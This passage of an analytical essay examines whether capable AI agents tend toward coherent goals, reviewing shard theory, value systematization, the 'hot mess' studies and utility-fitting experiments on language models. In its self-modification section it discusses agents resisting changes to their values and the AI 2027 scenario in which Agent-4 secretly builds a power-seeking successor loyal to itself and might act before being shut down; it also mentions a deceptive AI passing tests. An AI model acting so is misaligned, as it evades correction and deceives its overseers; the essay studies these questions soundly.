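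Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, describes how a self-modifying AI could have one property and want to keep it, or have a different one and want to keep that instead. Becoming consistent therefore does not determine which property the AI ends up with.

Turner and his critics disagree less about step 3 of the coherence argument than one might expect. A commenter asked whether an agent made of shards would eventually become something like an expected utility maximizer. The answer, part of which *Contra "Strong Coherence"* quotes as Turner's, was that a wide range of such minds would, but that this is "a somewhat mild statement". On this account, the agent chooses a utility function as a measuring stick, to get more of what it already cares about. It would not adopt one if it could see that doing so would fill half the universe with dog-like squiggles and half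 with diamond-like ones. It also would not spend much computation on becoming coherent about bizarre situations it never expects to meet.

The commenter wondered why it would stop there, since with a complete utility function the two shards would never conflict again, even in situations nobody had foreseen. The commenter added that shards may not be very clever and could pick a bad function, or one that suited them and was terrible for us. Turner's safeguard covers only results that the agent can foresee and dislikes, so it doesn't protect people whose interests none of the shards represent.

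An agent can also settle conflicts between its motives without plainly defeating any of them. In *Value Systematization* (2023), Richard Ngo gives that name to the process by which an agent comes to represent its existing values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Utilitarianism is one of his examples. Suppose someone values honesty, keeping promises and helping friends, notices that all of these usually make people happier, and decides that happiness was what mattered all along. They now have an answer when honesty and kindness conflict. But happiness also overrides the values it summarized, so they will lie whenever that makes people happier, and they may neglect a friend to help two strangers.

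The attraction some people feel to utilitarianism seems to be the best human evidence that a mind can move toward a single goal through reflection alone, without editing its neurons. It is also evidence that the movement usually stops early, since most of these people keep a long list of exceptions and would abandon the simple theory rather than their friends.

### Carrying it out

An agent may know how it would like to change and still not change, partly because its current motives can lead it to resist. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) observes that agents with most values would act to prevent further changes to those values, because an agent that stops valuing something will stop working for it. He was analyzing agents that already maximize expected utility, but if each motive in a conflicted agent can influence how the agent modifies itself, then a motive that a change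 would weaken gives the agent the same reason to resist that change. The self-protection that Omohundro warned about may therefore preserve incoherence in an agent that is not yet coherent, much as the vetoes do on Wentworth's committee.

The repair can also fail. For example, an agent might prefer apples to bananas, value bananas and oranges equally, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally. But it now values bananas and pears equally too, and it still prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, so its preferences still form a circle. A commenter objected that the most capable AIs would hardly fail at such a simple task, and that an agent that wants fruit only for some further purpose can look up the prices. The objection is right about fruit, but it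 is less clear what an agent should look up when it wants the conflicting things for their own sake.

Becoming more coherent also takes effort. Armstrong and colleagues, in their 2013 case study, counted people who neglect their own rationality or reject high-powered careers as evidence against Omohundro's argument. A commenter replied that a maximizer might do the same under human constraints. Learning takes years, and the commenter recalled reading that a master's degree brings the highest lifetime income because a doctorate takes too long. Mental abilities decline in middle age. People also discount the future, usually by at least 5% a year and often by more than 10%. At 10%, a benefit 20 years away is worth about 15% of what it would be worth today. Few AIs would face the same limits.

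This is a good reason not to expect AIs to be as slow to improve themselves as people are. It does not explain the inconsistencies that people could easily fix, such as the one in Allais's problem. It also makes human behavior weak evidence for or against Omohundro's thesis. If the thesis fits both people who try to improve themselves and people who don't, the self-improvement industry he cited is no evidence for it.

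Easy self-editing would not always make a mind more coherent, either. *If Anyone Builds It* compares drug addiction to a spiral of self-modifications, each of which makes the next more likely, and predicts that some people who could edit their own brains would take such a step and never be willing or able to turn back. Some might end up with more unified motives than they started with, but these would hardly be the motives they would have chosen.

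An agent can avoid most of these obstacles by building a successor instead of changing itself. Yudkowsky, in *Reflective stability*, gives the example of a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility is high enough. A satisficer may approve of building a maximizer as its successor because it expects the results to be good enough. A contributor to *Is strong coherence anti natural* similarly warns that systems with changeable values might turn themselves into optimizers with fixed values, even if doing so is a terrible idea.

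In the scenario *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, a fictional company asks Agent-4, the AI that does most of its research, to design a successor that will follow the company's rules. Agent-4 secretly has other aims, a complicated mix of drives that it has not yet sorted out. It leaves most of them unresolved and builds Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 is meant to gather power and resources and remove threats so that Agent-4 can work out later what it wants. Similarly, relatives who can't agree on what to do with an inheritance may appoint a trustee to protect it until they decide.

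The scenario shows a gap in the human counterexample, though it is not evidence that events will unfold this way. Agent-4 gets a single-minded agent to work on its behalf without becoming coherent itself. It only has to recognize that safety and resources would serve all its drives, which is much easier than deciding what to use them for. The plan's weak point is that Agent-4 has to make its successor loyal, which its own makers just failed to do with Agent-4. An AI that was unsure of its values and saw this risk would have good reason to wait, unless it expected people to shut it down first.

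## Whether capability and coherence rise together

An agent might become more coherent without trying to, if whatever makes it more capable also removes its inconsistencies. In people, capability and coherence seem fairly separate. People who want more influence earn money, befriend powerful people and study whatever their plans require. Sorting out conflicting desires involves different activities, such as taking long walks, reflecting for months, or trying unfamiliar ways of living to see which ones they like. Influence depends mostly on knowledge of the world rather than the self-knowledge needed to resolve inner conflicts, and people have limited time to pursue both. Some people spend their whole lives looking for inner unity and accomplish little else.

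Capability and coherence do overlap. A person who lies in bed all day grieving over the state of the world gets less of anything they might want, so they have a reason to change. Someone who knows they will scroll through their phone at midnight can leave it outside the bedroom. San Francisco's startup founders, an ambitious group, are known for meditation and psychedelics, though they may have taken these up because they were already successful.

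A stronger reply is that tasks require coherence, for humans and AIs alike. A person multiplying two ten-digit numbers by hand might need twenty minutes, and won't get the answer if they keep changing their mind about what they are doing. The longer and more varied a task is, the more steps have to serve the same result. AI companies want systems that can finish long tasks, and they have been getting them. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, an organization that tests AI models, measured tasks by how long they take a skilled person. They found that the length of tasks the best models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

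That is good evidence that goal-directedness increases with capability, at least during a task. It is much weaker evidence that the person or model doing the task has coherent goals beyond it. A person can multiply numbers accurately without knowing what they want from life. An AI model can likewise work steadily for one user's aim in one run and for the opposite aim in another. For its goals to persist across runs, something has to connect the runs, such as memory or continued learning. A single run could still do a lot of damage if it were long enough.

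Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could get the benefits of very advanced AI without building an agent that coherently pursues goals. Under his proposal, Comprehensive AI Services, many separate systems each do a bounded job, and some of those jobs are to develop new systems. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) had already given a reason to doubt that such an arrangement would last. It argued that users would prefer agents, because a system that acts for itself is faster than one that waits for a person to approve its advice, and can learn more by choosing which data to collect and what to compute. The industry has since moved toward agents, as Gwern expected. But most of today's agents work on bounded jobs that someone has given them, so part of Drexler's picture still holds.

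### Consistency and money in people

In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Syngjoo Choi and colleagues tested whether consistent people do better. They had 1,182 Dutch adults divide money between two accounts 25 times. Each account had an equal chance of being the one that paid out, and the exchange rate between the accounts changed each time. A participant's choices were consistent if some utility function over pairs of payoffs could explain all of them. The average consistency score was 0.88 out of 1, meaning the budgets would have had to shrink by about 12% for the contradictions to disappear. A score one standard deviation higher went with 15–19% more household wealth, even after the researchers accounted for income, education and family structure. People with more education and higher incomes also scored higher.

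This counts against the claim that coherence and capability are unrelated in people, although it can't show that consistency made people wealthier, because careful people may both save more and answer more consistently. The test also checks only some of the requirements for coherent preferences. It does not check the independence axiom, so someone who makes the popular choices in Allais's problem, which violate it, could still get a perfect score.

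Exploitation can make people more consistent too. Many people prefer a bet with a high chance of a small prize to one with a small chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the riskier bet, a pattern called preference reversal. Suppose someone prices the risky bet at $6 and the safe one at $4. An experimenter can sell them the risky bet for $6, swap it for the safe one, which they prefer, and buy that back for $4. They then own neither bet and are $2 poorer. Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu did this to people in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (1990), and three transactions were enough to eliminate the reversals.

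This is probably the best human evidence that people learn coherence from being money-pumped. But the conditions were unusually favorable, since the same trick was repeated and the loss was obvious. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Preference Reversal and Arbitrage* (1985) by Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien, exploitation had a weaker effect. It made the reversals smaller in dollar terms but no less frequent.

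John List studied a more ordinary kind of experience in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003). At a sports-card show, he gave each participant one of two collectibles of similar value and offered to swap it for the other. If owning an item made no difference, about half should have swapped. Around 45% of professional dealers swapped, but only about 23% of ordinary visitors did. List also found that visitors who traded often behaved much like dealers.

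Reluctance to swap does not by itself expose anyone to a money pump. Wentworth's committee of subagents, which keeps whatever it already has, would behave the same way and never suffer a sure loss. So List's result suggests that experience can also remove habits that do no harm beyond making people miss good bargains. Together, these experiments support a narrow version of the coherence argument, in which people lose the inconsistencies that regularly harm them in ways they notice.

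### The hot mess theory

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher, proposed in 2023 that more intelligent agents are less coherent, or more of a "hot mess". He tested this by asking colleagues, most of whom had worked in neuroscience or machine learning, to rank 60 animals, people, organizations and AI models. One group ranked them by intelligence and another by coherence. Within each category, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

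The survey measured impressions, and the raters disagreed widely about coherence. This is not surprising, because they had to judge at once whether an entity maximizes a single utility function, whether its goals are consistent, and whether it undermines itself. These roughly correspond to coherent preferences, goal-directedness and unified motives. A crow may also look less coherent than a sea anemone just because we understand less of its behavior.

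Even if the raters were right, more intelligent agents could still be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total ability multiplied by the fraction of that ability it applies coherently. An agent with an ability of 10 that applies 80% of it coherently has an effectiveness of 8, while one with an ability of 100 that applies 40% coherently has an effectiveness of 40. Google, for example, is probably less coherent than when it had ten employees, but it can do far more.

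Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced impressions with a measurement. Sohl-Dickstein was one of them. They gave models the same task many times and divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. A model that always makes the same mistake scores 0, and one whose errors cancel out scores 1.

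Consider a question with two options, A and B, where A is correct. Write A as (1, 0) and B as (0, 1), and measure error as squared distance, so that a right answer has an error of 0 and a wrong one has an error of 2. Averaging over ten attempts gives:

| Answers in ten attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A five times, B five times | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
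| A nine times, B once | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The model that is right 90% of the time has the highest error-incoherence. Error-incoherence measures what kind of errors a model makes, not how many, so a model can become more "incoherent" while becoming more reliable.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Their clearest result was that variance made up a larger share of the error on tasks where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Such tasks also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question that used more reasoning than the median with those that used less. The longer attempts had higher error-incoherence but were about as accurate.

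The results for model size were mixed. Hägele and colleagues sorted general-knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. As models got larger, error-incoherence fell on the easy questions but stayed level or rose noisily on the hardest ones. In another experiment, they trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the minimum of a mathematical function. Larger models came closer to the minimum, but their bias shrank faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error. In their blog summary, they call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent.

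The researchers found that averaging several answers lowers variance, as statistics predicts. Averaging is harder when an AI acts in the world, because it often cannot undo an action and try again. They conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

### What the hot mess results leave out

That conclusion goes well beyond the measurements. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong user RobertM points out that the paper's measure would rate a model with tiny variance and even tinier bias as highly incoherent, though it almost never fails, and would rate a rock as perfectly coherent. He also argues that the small models in the optimization experiment were biased because they lacked ability, so their bias isn't evidence about whether a capable model would pursue the wrong goal. These errors also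 wouldn't reveal the goal of a deceptive AI that behaved well during testing.

A commenter added that the best strategy is sometimes random. A perfect rock-paper-scissors player varies its moves from game to game while consistently trying to win.

Comparing attempts at the same question does not fully separate reasoning length from difficulty either. On many questions, a short plausible chain of reasoning can support only one or two of the options, while a longer one can support more. Longer attempts would then give more varied answers even if longer reasoning did not make the model less stable.

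Another commenter argued that the measure is relevant because an AI that was very good at achieving things but had learned the wrong goal would fail consistently, since it would keep steering toward that goal. Finding mostly inconsistent failures is therefore some evidence against this kind of AI. That seems right for the models tested, but it is weak evidence about much more capable ones, especially since the tasks had clear right answers and left little room for a hidden goal to affect the answers a model gave.

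A reply on behalf of the researchers accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment. It suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. In the terms used here, the study measured only the run-to-run consistency of errors. The results show that capability does not automatically make a model's mistakes uniform, but they leave open whether capable models have coherent preferences or unified motives.

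Performance can also rise together with a different kind of coherence, the match between a model's plan and its own later behavior. A model trained to predict actions can be prompted to predict those of someone who reaches a goal. It may then choose a first step that works only if the later steps differ from those the model would actually take. Karwowski and Douglas (2026), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, proved that retraining such a model on its own actions reduces this mismatch and increases the reward it earns.

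### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

The most direct evidence that more capable models have more coherent preferences comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked 23 models which of two they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, then calculated how often a model chose each outcome.

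They fitted these choices with a model from psychology in which the value of each outcome varies randomly around an average. If outcome x has average value μₓ and variance σₓ², and likewise for y, the chance of choosing x is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If x is worth 1 more than y on average and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The test of coherence is how well the fitted values predict choices that were not used to fit them.

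Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models, as judged by their scores on a general-knowledge exam, made more predictable choices and had fewer circular preferences. Among the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. The value these models gave to a gamble was also closer to its expected utility. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time.

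This is a real trend toward coherent preferences, but part of it may arise because weak models barely understand the options and so choose almost at random, which produces many preference cycles. The coherence argument depends on a further change, in which models that already understand the options keep moving toward perfect consistency at high levels of capability.

One of the study's findings is evidence against this. The choices of larger, more capable models better fit hyperbolic discounting, a pattern common in people that can make their choices inconsistent over time. Under this pattern, the value of a reward falls steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. Suppose an agent divides the value of a reward by 1 + 0.2t if it arrives in t months. It prefers $100 now to $110 next month, which is worth only about $92 to it. But it prefers $110 in 31 months, worth about $15.30,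 to $100 in 30 months, worth about $14.30. If it still discounts the same way 30 months later, it will reverse that choice and take the $100.

### Order, prompts and forced choices

Mazeika and colleagues repeated their test with different languages, phrasings, typographical errors and labels for the options, and the rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed little. The order of the options mattered more. When models had no clear preference, they sometimes chose "A" every time, or "B" every time, whichever outcome it stood for. The researchers treated this as a way of expressing indifference, and counting it as a 50–50 choice made the utility functions fit better.

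But someone who must choose cannot report having no preference. A preferential gap and exact indifference can therefore look the same in a forced-choice test, so the test gives little evidence about completeness. Adding a small bonus to one option, as with the Fabergé egg, would distinguish them. Forced choices can also make preferences look stronger than they are. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that models rated the lives of people from different countries unequally on a scale with no neutral option, but much more equally when they could answer neutrally.

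Later tests give conflicting results on how well a single ranking describes the choices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports almost perfect transitivity, from 0.957 for a small Qwen model to 1.000 for Llama 3.1 70B and OpenAI's leading models. The models did worse on independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding a third option does not change how an agent ranks the first two. This differs from the independence axiom that Allais's problem tests.

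In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) found more serious inconsistencies when they had seven models compare city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, jokes, and people whom a runaway car might kill. GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. Even when the researchers held the prompt and the order of the options fixed, choices violated the pattern expected from one noisy ranking, so changes in the prompt or the order cannot explain those violations.

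Their general test assumes that every item is equally noisy, while the statistical model in *Utility Engineering* allows some outcomes to be noisier than others. Some violations could therefore be compatible with that model, but not a genuine cycle like the one involving the athlete. Chawla and colleagues often got better predictions by assuming that a language model switches between several consistent rankings. One ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B on the runaway-car questions, but it needed about three for jokes. That resembles a mind made of shards more than an agent with one utility function, though we can't tell from the statistics what is happening inside the language model.

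People also use models to estimate what someone else wants. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for items and for exchanges between them. No single utility function could reproduce the answers. Because the models were estimating somebody else's preferences, this is evidence about the consistency of their judgments rather than their own preferences.

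### From preferences to effort

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the fitting procedure on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The fitted values correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing. Individual models averaged between 93.4% and 95.6%, and the small Qwen3.5 9B, at 93.6%, did about as well as the others. The original finding therefore holds up in newer models, but coherence showed little sign of still rising with capability among these seven.

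They then tested whether the models would work for the outcomes they had ranked highly. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. They told the model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. The model had ranked that outcome either high or low. Other AI models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. Entries written for a highly ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

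The models could have done better work, since their entries beat ordinary ones 76.8% of the time when the prompt stressed the importance of making an effort. A model may have doubted that the sponsor existed, but promised consequences did sometimes affect the quality of the entries. Those written for a plainly harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no cause attached. So the models had fairly coherent preferences when asked to choose, but they did not work harder for what they had said they preferred. Coherent preferences in a questionnaire are therefore poor evidence of the goal-directedness that makes an AI dangerous.
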